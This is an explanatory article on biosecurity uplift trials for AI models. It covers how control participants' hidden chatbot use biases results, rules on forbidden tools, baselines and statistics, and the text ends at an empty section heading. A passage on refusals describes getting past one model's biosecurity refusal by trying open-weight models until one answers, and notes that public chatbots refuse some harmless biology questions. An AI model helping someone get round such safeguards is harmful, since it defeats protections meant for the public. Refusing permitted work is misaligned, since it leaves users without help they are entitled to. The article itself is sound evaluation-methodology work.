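# When control participants use their own AI tools in biosecurity uplift trials

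## What uplift trials measure and why some participants must work without AI

A biosecurity uplift trial estimates how much an AI model helps people with the kind of biological work that could contribute to a weapon. The organizers give all participants the same task, which some do with the model and the others do without it. Uplift is the improvement in performance that access to the model causes. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these trials to help judge whether a model needs extra safeguards before release.

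The design comes from medicine, where researchers compare patients who take a drug with patients who do not. It suits AI less well in one respect, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in the comparison group of a drug trial can rarely get the drug. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. One expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a clinical trial, especially when the comparison group has internet access.

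### Who takes part and what they do

Most participants in published trials have been novices, because much of the worry is that a chatbot might replace years of training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial with 527 non-experts that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the biology part needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in one. A few trials recruit people with doctorates instead.

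Participants in uplift trials do a stand-in task rather than build a weapon, and in most published trials that task involves no lab work. In the trials reported in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans against a rubric. Other trials use problem sets. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked at a computer on biology questions and coding problems, some for as long as 13 hours, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

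Laboratory trials are rarer, and most are very small. Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2024, and the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was also too small to give a statistically significant result. The large exception is a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks, which included growing human cells and assembling DNA, together resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants tried to make an adeno-associated virus, a type not known to cause disease, that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein.

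### Assignment and comparison

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be younger, keener or already better at the task, so comparing users with non-users would mix those differences up with the effect of the model. Random assignment avoids this by letting chance decide who gets the AI, so that any other differences between the groups are also due to chance. The treatment arm is the participants assigned to have the model, usually along with ordinary internet access. The control arm is those assigned to work without AI, usually with only the internet.

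In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the treatment arm and 76 to the control arm. The staff who assessed the work did not know which arm it came from. Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the treatment arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed three core tasks, the trial's main measure. Chance could easily explain that difference. For cell culture alone, the success rates were 68.8% and 55.3%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

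Graders can work without knowing which arm a participant is in, but participants know whether they have been given AI. In the Active Site trial, control participants' belief that AI would have helped them grew between the second week and the eighth, while treatment participants' belief that it was helping them declined. Control participants may therefore have more reason to break the rule against using AI as a long trial goes on.

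### Why the comparison is with the internet

Researchers usually define an uplift study as one that measures an AI model's effect on human performance relative to "status quo tools" such as internet search. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety evaluations proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), adopts this definition from earlier work. The comparison includes internet search because much of biology is already public. If control participants worked from memory, the model's measured effect would include the benefit of information they could have found with a search engine. Anthropic similarly says that AI's usefulness has to be measured against the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

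AI is now part of the status quo too, so a trial could let control participants use last year's chatbot. That trial would measure how much the new model adds to the old ones, but not how much AI adds to a person's abilities overall. A series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the one before, could pass every such test while the total help from AI became very large. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic explicitly measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker.

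The control arm has to represent people working roughly as they did a few years ago, which gets harder to arrange every year. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described very different control arms, with resources ranging from basic internet search to help from human experts. Paskov and colleagues warn that readers will misinterpret an uplift figure if they do not know which resources the control participants had.

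### How developers use the result

Some developers tie the measured difference directly to a decision. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the model would count as giving "material" uplift if it improved some measure of plan quality by at least 10% of that measure's range, with statistical significance. It had to do so both when participants used it from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological part of the trial met this rule; the biology part did not. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test before wider release.

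When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on a stricter tier of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because its evaluations no longer let it rule out that the model could help people with a basic technical education develop such weapons. Under that kind of policy, a small difference between the trial's arms is part of what allows a company to leave the stricter protections off.

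Hidden AI use in the control arm matters more than ordinary noise would, because it can make the model look safer than it is. If control participants secretly consult a chatbot and it helps them, their scores rise and the gap between the arms shrinks. For example, suppose a model truly improves plans by 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100%, which is over the limit under Amazon's rule. If forbidden AI use raises the control average by 3 points, the trial measures an improvement of only 9 points, and the model passes.

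Some thresholds don't depend on the control group's results. In one trial in the Mythos Preview card, biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these errors. They averaged 4.3. Cheating by the controls could not have changed that average, which comes only from the treatment arm. It could have affected the accompanying claim that participants with the model did significantly better than those without, but it would have made the difference look smaller.

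A falsely reassuring result also affects people outside the company that produced it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the Active Site result and its bearing on the overall risk from biology, then surveyed them again once they knew the outcome. The models had helped less than most of them expected. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists complacency and underinvestment in safety among the consequences of underestimating AI. Such an error matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because that release is often irreversible, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

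Cheating is only one possible reason for a small difference between the arms, and often not the most likely one. In the Active Site trial, so few people in either arm finished the core tasks that the team calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI was also not very good at the work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reports that the mid-2025 models had frequently given wrong advice, for example on which DNA fragments to use, where a 2026 model gave the right answer. By comparison, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI, all of them only occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the trial's conclusions.

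### Contamination and three problems that resemble it

Contamination occurs when control participants use the kind of AI help that the trial meant to withhold from them. A participant might paste the task into a chatbot at home, or take an AI-written answer from a search page without thinking of it as AI. Both count as contamination, regardless of intent, because the analysis treats these participants as having worked without AI.

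Treatment participants who ignore the model can also narrow the gap between the arms, as contamination does. In the Active Site trial, use in the treatment arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40% of the arm never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But low use may be informative, since people outside a trial also neglect tools they have. Organizers can also see who used the AI they supplied by checking its logs, while they have no logs of a control participant's private chatbot account.

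Participants may also help one another. If someone in the treatment arm shares the model's advice over lunch, a control participant benefits without using an AI tool. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover and reserve "contamination" for direct access to AI. The two need different safeguards, because blocking websites doesn't stop participants from talking and keeping the arms in separate rooms doesn't stop a control participant from using AI on a phone.

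Dropout can also bias a trial's result. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, 13 in the treatment arm and 12 in the control arm. Because the losses were so even, they probably did little to bias the comparison. If the weakest control participants had given up in frustration while their counterparts with AI stayed on, comparing those who remained would have understated the model's benefit. A different pattern of dropout could have overstated it, whereas contamination lowers the measured benefit when the help control participants get works.

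### Why trained scientists are the harder case

Most of the published evidence comes from novices, but the safety question is increasingly about experts. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, so its assessment depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. An uplift trial to estimate that needs trained biologists who will work without AI.

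It is hard to keep working scientists from using AI. A scientist may well have a paid chatbot account and routinely open it when a protocol fails. The software she uses to write, code and search the literature may also have AI built in, so avoiding it takes deliberate effort. Paskov and colleagues say that this integration of AI into everyday work makes a control condition harder to define and enforce. They are describing workplaces in general, though, and don't measure how many life scientists use AI or how often.

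Experts are also harder to supervise. The Active Site participants came to one laboratory and worked on computers that the organizers had locked down. Experts have jobs, and a task that challenges them may take days, some of it done at home. Paskov and colleagues write that a long, realistic study runs a greater risk of contamination, while a short, tightly controlled one may not reflect how people really use AI.

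Experts may also gain more each time they break the rule against using AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers, which novices often cannot do. If they are right, ten minutes with a chatbot could help a virologist in the control arm more than an undergraduate, and a rate of rule-breaking that did not affect the results among novices could affect them among professionals.

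Expert trials have small control arms, so even one control participant who uses AI could affect the results. The virus-protocol trial in the Mythos Preview card had six internet-only controls, so one such participant would have been a sixth of the arm. An earlier trial in the same series had 11 controls. Participants in the virus-protocol trial had 16 hours of working time within three days. Anthropic's account of the trial describes the task, the grading and the hours, but not how the company kept the controls from using AI.

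There is therefore little evidence on how often trained scientists break a no-AI rule. The figure of 4 in 76 comes from self-reports by closely supervised novices, so it should not be applied to professionals working on their own machines. Much of the data on contamination comes from novices or from trials outside biology, and anyone planning a trial with experts has to reason by analogy from those cases.

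## Deciding which AI use is forbidden

Organizers have to spell out which uses of AI are forbidden, rather than just telling control participants not to use it, because so much ordinary software now has AI built in. Their rule also determines what counts as contamination. For example, reading an AI overview (an answer written by a language model that Google and other search engines show above or among their ordinary results) breaks the rules of some trials but not others.

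### How AI reaches a control participant

A chatbot on a personal account can give the most help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with chatbots outscored internet-only experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, but a scientist in a control arm who pastes a similar question into a chatbot could well get a better answer than her own. She would know she was doing it, and a rule against it is easy to write.

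For computational work, a coding assistant may help as much as a chatbot. These assistants run inside the editor or notebook where a scientist writes code, and they can do anything from finishing a line to writing and running a whole analysis. A participant who has accepted grayed-out suggestions with the tab key for years may not think of them as AI. Organizers should therefore name the assistants, as Hong and colleagues did when they listed GitHub Copilot among language-model tools. They should also say that ordinary completion of variable names, which editors offered long before these assistants existed, is allowed.

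An AI overview can supply a missing fact or outline a method, but it is too short to guide a project. AI search modes, such as Google's AI Mode, take follow-up questions and can help as much as a chatbot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that many people who see overviews may not realize that AI wrote them. A rule against reading overviews is also hard to obey, because they usually appear at the top of the page, where participants see them before they can look away. Requiring a kind of search that doesn't produce overviews works better. Control participants in *LLM Novice Uplift*, for example, had to use Google's "Web" tab, which shows only links.

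Office programs, literature databases and laboratory software increasingly include AI assistants. These might summarize a paper or draft a methods section, which saves time but seldom solves a hard problem. Participants can easily miss them, since a summary at the top of a database record looks like part of the record. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* notes that searchers now come across AI-generated answers in proprietary literature databases, but gives no figure for how often. Vendors add these features in routine updates, so a list of banned products soon goes out of date and the rule also needs a general clause. Websites add AI features too. Control participants in the Active Site trial could read Reddit, but Hong and colleagues classed Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, as a language model.

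No rule can cover web pages written with AI, because readers often can't recognize them. Such a page usually helps no more than any other page on the same subject, because it wasn't written to answer the participant's own question. Both arms can also read the same web.

Participants can also get help between sessions, for example by asking a chatbot at home why that afternoon's experiment failed. Hong and colleagues barred both arms from studying anything related to the tasks between sessions, so nobody had to decide which kinds of study involved AI. This rule suits novices in a supervised laboratory. Experts working on a long task will read and think about it in the evening whatever the rules are, so the only realistic restriction for them is a ban on AI use at all hours.

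Colleagues are harder to deal with, because one of them may pass on a chatbot's advice as her own and the participant may never find out. That advice could be very good if the colleague is an expert who has removed the mistakes. The simplest rule is to bar participants from asking anyone for help. Hong et al. barred email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post in them. The experts in *LLM Novice Uplift* could not consult colleagues either. This rule makes a trial somewhat less realistic, since scientists normally ask each other for help.

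### Hard cases for biologists

A literal ban on "AI" would remove tools that many biologists regard as ordinary equipment. AlphaFold, for example, is AI that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, but it can't explain a failed experiment or write a plan. A ban on "language models" would also cover the protein language models biologists use, which learn patterns in amino-acid sequences rather than in text. If the trial is about a chatbot, it is sensible to give both arms the same predictors, because removing them from the control arm alone would make their benefit look like the chatbot's. Software that accepts a request in words, picks the tools and interprets the output belongs with the chatbots. Hong and colleagues mention one such system, Biomni Lab.

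If translation and grammar tools are forbidden, a control participant writing in her second language may lose marks for unclear prose that someone in the treatment arm could have the model polish. The trial would then count better English as uplift in biology. Giving both arms a dedicated translation tool avoids much of this problem. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, used Google Translate to put 500 search queries into Chinese and found all 100 that they checked acceptable, though a protocol is harder to translate than a query. Chatbots should stay off limits even for translation, because they may correct the science along with the language. Grammar checkers that rewrite paragraphs carry the same risk, but those that only underline mistakes are harmless.

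Some participants will have learned part of their biology or programming from a chatbot before the trial. Organizers can't remove that knowledge, and using it doesn't break the rule, which governs what people do during the trial. Random assignment spreads these participants across both arms, so they don't bias the comparison, but they do affect how to interpret it. Today's scientists may know more than those of 2023 because AI taught them, or they may cope worse without AI because they have come to rely on it. McCaslin and colleagues report that several practitioners recommend recording participants' experience with AI, which lets analysts take it into account. In the Active Site trial, everyone took a four-hour course on language models before random assignment, so the control participants also learned to use tools that they then had to avoid.

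A chatbot conversation about the task that a participant saves the night before work begins helps as much as a live one, so the ban should start when participants learn what the task is.

### Choosing the baseline

The tools the control arm may use depend on the baseline, meaning the working conditions the trial compares the new model against. Organizers have four main options.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Control participant reads an AI overview | Control participant uses last year's chatbot |
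|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | How much does AI of every kind help? | Contamination | Contamination |
| An internet like that of 2023 | How much has AI added since then? | Contamination | Contamination |
| The internet as it now is | How much does a chatbot add to ordinary searching? | Part of the baseline | Contamination |
| Usual tools, with only the new model withheld | How much does this model add to what people already have? | Part of the baseline | Part of the baseline |

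Banning all AI in the control group gives the sharpest contrast with the treatment group and sounds like the simplest rule. Taken strictly, it rules out AlphaFold and arguably search engines, which use machine learning to rank pages. Hardly any scientists work without these tools, so the result would overstate what they gain from a new model. The Active Site trial and *LLM Novice Uplift* both banned language models rather than all AI.

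Company safety policies tend to set their baseline at a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its threshold for help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed, a risk McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting".

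But organizers can't restore the internet of 2023, so control participants will read papers and pages that have appeared since, some of them written by AI. A cutoff date can also allow more than organizers intend. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a literal version of Anthropic's example would allow control participants to use it. A trial that bans every chatbot has a somewhat lower baseline than one that allows GPT-4, and may show more uplift.

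Accepting the internet as it now is makes a trial easier to run, and its control participants search the way people really do. But this baseline keeps changing. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs, that used existing resources, meaning the internet, as its baseline. The internet has changed since then. According to Xu and colleagues, Google offered AI overviews in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 by 2025. A search company could also switch to a stronger model halfway through a trial, and the organizers might not notice.

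Withholding only the new model has a large practical advantage with experts. They keep the tools they use every day and have little reason to cheat, and they can't get the new model elsewhere if the developer hasn't released it. This baseline also suits decisions about release, which depend on what the model adds to those already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) applies that reasoning to models rather than people. OpenAI's researchers trained an open-weight model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks and compared it with models that anyone could already download. On biological risk, it scored about the same or slightly higher.

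The drawback is that the difference between the arms will usually be small, so the trial needs many more participants to detect it, and biologists with doctorates are scarce and expensive. A company that also wants to know how much AI helps in total could add a third arm without AI, if it can recruit enough people.

### How often search engines show AI overviews

The difference between today's internet and that of 2023 depends partly on how often a search returns an AI answer. Published rates for Google in 2026 range from 14% to 97%, and the choice of queries probably explains much of the gap.

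Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending US queries in March and April, using a fresh browser profile each time, and got an overview for 13.7% of them. More than half of the queries were about sports. The rate was 39.9% for science queries, 26.6% for health queries, 58.1% for queries of six or more words, 64.7% for questions, and 84.3% for questions beginning with "how". *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that longer queries and questions produced more overviews, using data from March 2025.

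Li and colleagues got a far higher figure, with Overviews appearing for 97.0% of English queries. They took a random sample of queries that people had typed into Bing and entered them into Google from Milan in June and July, while logged in to a Google account. Commercial trackers report rates in between. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives about 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, and The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* cites a Similarweb estimate of nearly four in ten for US searches.

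None of these figures describes working scientists. Biologists who are troubleshooting probably type long questions, so their rate may be in the upper part of the range, but Google says it holds back overviews on dangerous topics, which could lower the rate for some biosecurity tasks. Organizers can measure the rate for their own task by rerunning the searches from a pilot. Even at 13.7%, someone who makes 20 searches has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one overview if the searches are independent, so a control arm that uses ordinary Google will almost certainly see some AI answers.

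Many people who see an AI overview seem to stop there, though seeing one isn't the same as using it. Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an overview appeared and in 15% when none did. Part of that gap may arise because Google shows overviews for questions that a short answer can settle. The answers aren't always sound, either. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in overviews.

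### A worked rule for a computational biology task

Suppose biologists with doctorates have two days to rank 40 variants of an industrial enzyme by how well each is likely to withstand heat. They submit the ranking, a short explanation and their code. The organizers want to know how much a new chatbot helps compared with an internet like that of 2023, and they decide to allow no chatbots in the control arm, not even those of that year. Their instruction to control participants might read:

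> From the moment you receive the task until you submit it, do not use any tool that writes text, code or plans in reply to a request. This applies at all hours and on all devices. Do not ask other people for help with the task. The list below takes priority over this general rule.

Participants may use a "logged" tool, but they note when they used it and what for.

| Tool | Status | Terms |
|---|---|---|
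| Search engine showing only links | Allowed | Use the link-only page that the organizers specify |
| Spelling and grammar checker | Allowed | Corrections only, with rewriting switched off |
| Structure predictors and protein language models | Logged | Same versions in both arms |
| Dedicated translation program | Logged | Same program in both arms |
| Participant's own scripts from before the trial | Logged | Allowed even if AI helped to write them, but not if they were made for this task |
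| AI overview that appears despite the settings | Logged | Note the query, then return to the link-only page |
| Coding assistant in an editor or notebook | Forbidden | Ordinary completion of variable names is fine |
| Chatbots and AI search modes | Forbidden | Includes biology-specific assistants and those inside office or reference software |

The list includes seeing an AI overview by accident because this counts as contamination in the analysis but isn't misconduct. Participants who expect to lose their pay over it probably won't report it.

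The treatment arm follows the same list but may also use the chatbot under test. If the organizers had chosen the scientists' usual tools as the baseline, both forbidden rows would be "allowed" in both arms, and the control arm would have to avoid only the new model.

Someone will still ask about a tool that isn't on the list. The organizers should send their answer to everyone in both arms and record the date, because participants may already have used the tool by then.

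## How AI use in the control arm changes the result

Contamination narrows the gap between the arms by an amount that depends on how many control participants use AI and how much it helps each one. Under some simplifying assumptions, organizers can estimate this loss before the trial starts and recruit more people to allow for it. When those assumptions fail, the same amount of rule-breaking can have a larger or smaller effect than estimated, and occasionally it makes the model look more helpful than it is.

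### The simple case

Suppose that using AI raises everyone's chance of success by the same amount, whichever arm they are in. If nobody used it, both arms would have the same success rate, apart from chance. AI then raises each arm's rate by its effect times the share of that arm using it. When analysts subtract one rate from the other, the common starting rate cancels out, which leaves:

> measured difference = effect of using AI × difference in use

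The difference in use is the share of the treatment arm that uses AI minus the share of the control arm that uses it. If 90% of the treatment arm and 15% of the control arm use AI, the difference is 75 percentage points, and the trial measures three-quarters of the effect.

When planning the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues expected, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap of 21.6 points. (The actual rates were far lower.) If everyone in the treatment arm and 15% of the control arm used AI, the control arm's expected rate would be 18.8 + 0.15 × 21.6, or 22.0%, and the gap would be 18.4 points. If 30% of controls used AI, the gap would be 15.1 points.

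Contamination at these levels is common in at least one other field. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found 23 mental health trials that had measured the share of control participants who received the treatment. The median was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. But this contamination came mainly from clinicians who treated both arms and from contact between people in different arms, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often scientists would use a chatbot. Even if the occasional use reported by 4 of the 76 Active Site controls had helped as much as full access, it would have reduced the planned gap by only about 1 point.

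### Sample size and power

A smaller gap in results between the arms is harder to distinguish from chance. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so if contamination halves the gap, the trial needs four times as many people to keep the same power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. The sample needed is therefore roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference in AI use between the arms. The economist David McKenzie explains this rule in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*. By his figures, a trial with a difference in use of 50 percentage points needs 4 times the sample it would need with full compliance, and one with a difference of 25 points needs 16 times.

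Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires about 75 people per arm. If 15% of controls use AI, the rule gives 75 ÷ 0.85², or about 104 per arm. The full formula for comparing two percentages gives a higher number, 108, because success rates closer to 50% vary more by chance. The table uses the full formula and assumes everyone in the treatment arm uses AI. The risk ratio is the treatment arm's success rate divided by the control arm's.

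| Controls using AI | Control success rate | Gap | Risk ratio | Needed per arm for 90% power | Power with 75 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 21.6 points | 2.1 | 75 | 90% |
| 15% | 22.0% | 18.4 points | 1.8 | 108 | 79% |
| 30% | 25.3% | 15.1 points | 1.6 | 164 | 63% |

Recruiting more people restores statistical power but doesn't correct the estimate. With 15% contamination, the estimated effect of a model whose true effect is 21.6 points would average 18.4, whatever the size of the trial. A very large trial would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* gives the same warning about medical trials. To recover the full effect, analysts need to know how many people in each arm used AI.

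In small trials, the amount of contamination also depends on chance. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning had groups of 8 to 10 people. If each of ten control participants has a 15% chance of using AI, there is about a 20% chance that none of them does and about an 18% chance that three or more do. The formula gives the average loss over many such trials, but the loss in any one trial could be quite different.

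### Ratios and thresholds

A small amount of contamination can push a risk ratio below a threshold. Suppose a developer decided that a model was dangerous if it doubled the success rate. At the rates Hong and colleagues planned for, the expected ratio would drop below 2 once 6.5% of controls used AI, or about five people in an arm of 76.

The risk ratio also depends on which arm departs from its assignment. If 15% of the treatment arm ignored the model and no controls used AI, the gap would again be 18.4 points, but the risk ratio would be about 2.0 instead of 1.8. The ratios differ because the denominator is the control arm's success rate, which rises only when controls use AI. So if a reader has only the ratio, knowing the difference in AI use between the arms isn't enough to work out how much the ratio fell.

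When few participants succeed, the ratio of success rates between arms is not very informative, because one person can change it a lot. In the Active Site trial, four treatment participants and five controls completed the core tasks, which gives a treatment-to-control ratio of 0.79. If one of the controls had succeeded only because of a chatbot, the ratio would have been 0.99 without that help. Nothing suggests that this happened.

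With a fixed threshold, contamination matters most when the true effect is only slightly above it. Under Amazon's 10% rule, if everyone in the treatment arm uses the model, a true improvement of 11% of the range would be measured as 10% when about 9% of controls use AI. For a true improvement of 20%, the same would happen if half of controls used AI. The rule also required statistical significance, which a smaller gap is less likely to reach.

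In Amazon's design, one group of participants planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues compared the group's first-day plans with those of people who had the model from the start, and also used them as the baseline for the group's improvement on the second day. Anyone in this group who secretly used AI on the first day would probably have reduced both measured effects, and the rule required both to reach the limit.

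### When AI helps some people more than others

AI helps some participants more than others. The gap between the arms then equals the average gain among treatment participants who use AI, multiplied by their share of the arm, minus the same product for the control arm. The gap therefore depends on how much AI helps the particular controls who break the rule, and they may not be typical.

Some controls may turn to AI only when they are stuck. On a pass-or-fail task, each of them tends to reduce the measured effect more than a randomly chosen control using AI would, because the help goes to people who would otherwise have failed. In the Active Site plan, 18.8% of participants would have succeeded without AI. If AI never turns a success into a failure, an average effect of 21.6 points across everyone means an effect of 26.6 points among the rest. If 15% of controls use AI and all of them would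 otherwise have failed, the gap between the arms falls to 17.6 points, compared with 18.4 if the AI users were a random sample of controls. The gap shrinks less if people get stuck on things a chatbot can't fix, such as clumsy pipetting, or ask for help too late to finish.

The loss could be much larger if the most able scientists gain the most from AI and are also the most likely to use it. If 15% of controls use it and gain twice the average, the gap falls to 15.1 points, the same as if 30% used it and gained the average amount. In the treatment arm, higher uptake among the people who gain most instead limits the loss of power. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives an example in which power falls from 99.7% to 64.7% when only half of the treatment arm takes up a program, but only to 90.4% if that half consists of the people who gain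 most.

Able scientists may not gain the most from AI. On an easy task they may succeed without it, in which case using it against the rules doesn't change a pass-or-fail result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no evidence that the benefit in cell culture depended on prior experience with biology or with language models. But all their participants were novices, so the trial could not show how experts would benefit.

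### Weaker chatbots and refusals

A control participant's own chatbot may be less helpful than the model under test. If it helps half as much, 15% contamination lowers the planned gap only to 20.0 points. It may also refuse to answer, because public chatbots block some biology questions, including harmless ones, while developers often test their models with safeguards off, as Active Site did.

Refusals don't reliably keep AI help out of the control arm, because a determined participant can try other models until one gives a useful answer. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes giving several models a question about removing human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave answers that a molecular biologist graded at 85%, and DeepSeek's took less than four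 minutes and cost five cents. This was one question, graded by one person.

The help available can also change during a trial. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tracks how models respond to a fixed set of biology prompts, and in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rises from about 37% to 57% in early November. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study. This keeps the treatment constant, but control participants' own chatbots can still improve as new models are released. By the end of a long trial, controls who cheat could have a better model than the treatment group, and the loss would then be larger than the simple formula predicts.

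### One question can be enough

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it helped. A single answer may correct a scientist who has spent a day analyzing the wrong gene, while someone else may chat for hours without learning anything useful. In the Active Site treatment arm, people who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable benefit.

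Measuring contamination by hours of AI use can understate it. If controls used AI in 2% of their working hours, an analyst might put that figure into the formula and expect the difference between the arms to shrink very little. But if that 2% consists of one decisive question from each participant, the arms may hardly differ. The relevant figure for the formula is the share of control participants who got decisive help, and occasional users count in full if their few questions were the important ones.

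### Wrong advice

If the controls' chatbot is poor and misleads those who use it, while the tested model is good, contamination lowers the control arm's success rate and makes the tested model look more helpful than it is. If both give the same bad advice, AI lowers performance in both arms, and contamination hides part of the harm. In the simple case, where both tools have the same effect, contamination always pulls the result toward zero, whether AI helps or hurts.

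The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how far the models' wrong advice spread in the Active Site trial's molecular cloning task. Participants assembled two plasmids (rings of DNA), which required picking the right pieces from 17 fragments and choosing a method for joining them. Both choices depend on reading sequences, so a model could in principle have made them without laboratory skill.

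In the trial's original count, 56 of the 60 people in the treatment arm who requested materials requested the right fragments. Only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records, analyzed their conversations with the models and checked their laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The team therefore recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt.

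On the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and another 4 used the wrong method, so just over half made their final attempt with a plan that could not work. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the trial's low uplift to the models' mistakes. The mid-2025 models also performed much worse than 2026 models when prompts were poorly written.

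These counts come only from the treatment arm, so they don't show that people with AI did worse than people without it. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, though they used the original coding. They also tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the treatment arm was ahead at all but the last step of cloning. The advice on cloning seems to have helped little and may have done some harm.

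A control participant who secretly asked a mid-2025 chatbot which fragments to use could easily have gained nothing, whereas a 2026 model would probably give her the right answer. The same rate of rule-breaking may therefore distort a trial's results more today than in 2025. If a 2025 trial's results held up despite some contamination, that is only weak evidence that the next trial's results will too.

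### Discouraged controls and controls who try harder

Participants who know they are in the control arm may behave differently even if they never use AI. Some will be disappointed and put in less effort, which lowers the control arm's results and overstates uplift. This problem is familiar in medicine, and *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* mentions avoiding "disappointment" effects as one reason researchers assign treatments to whole groups rather than individuals.

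Some control participants will work harder to prove that they can manage without AI, which raises the control arm's results and makes the trial understate uplift. A scientist who takes pride in her expertise might well react this way, particularly if she sees the trial as a contest between people and machines.

These reactions can offset the effect of contamination or add to it. If discouragement lowered the control arm's success rate by 3 points, it would almost exactly cancel the effect of 15% contamination in the Active Site plan, and the trial would report nearly the right answer by accident. If extra effort raised the rate by 3 points, the gap would instead shrink from 18.4 points to 15.4. Disappointment can also cause contamination. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, people in a control group learn about the treatment's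 possible benefits when they join a trial, so unsurprisingly some try to get it elsewhere.

The Active Site trial found no sign of a large difference in motivation, as both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout. Hourly pay and a completion bonus probably kept some discouraged participants working. The participants were also novices with almost no laboratory experience, so their reactions are a poor guide to how working scientists would react to losing a tool they use every day.

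## Keeping AI out of the control arm

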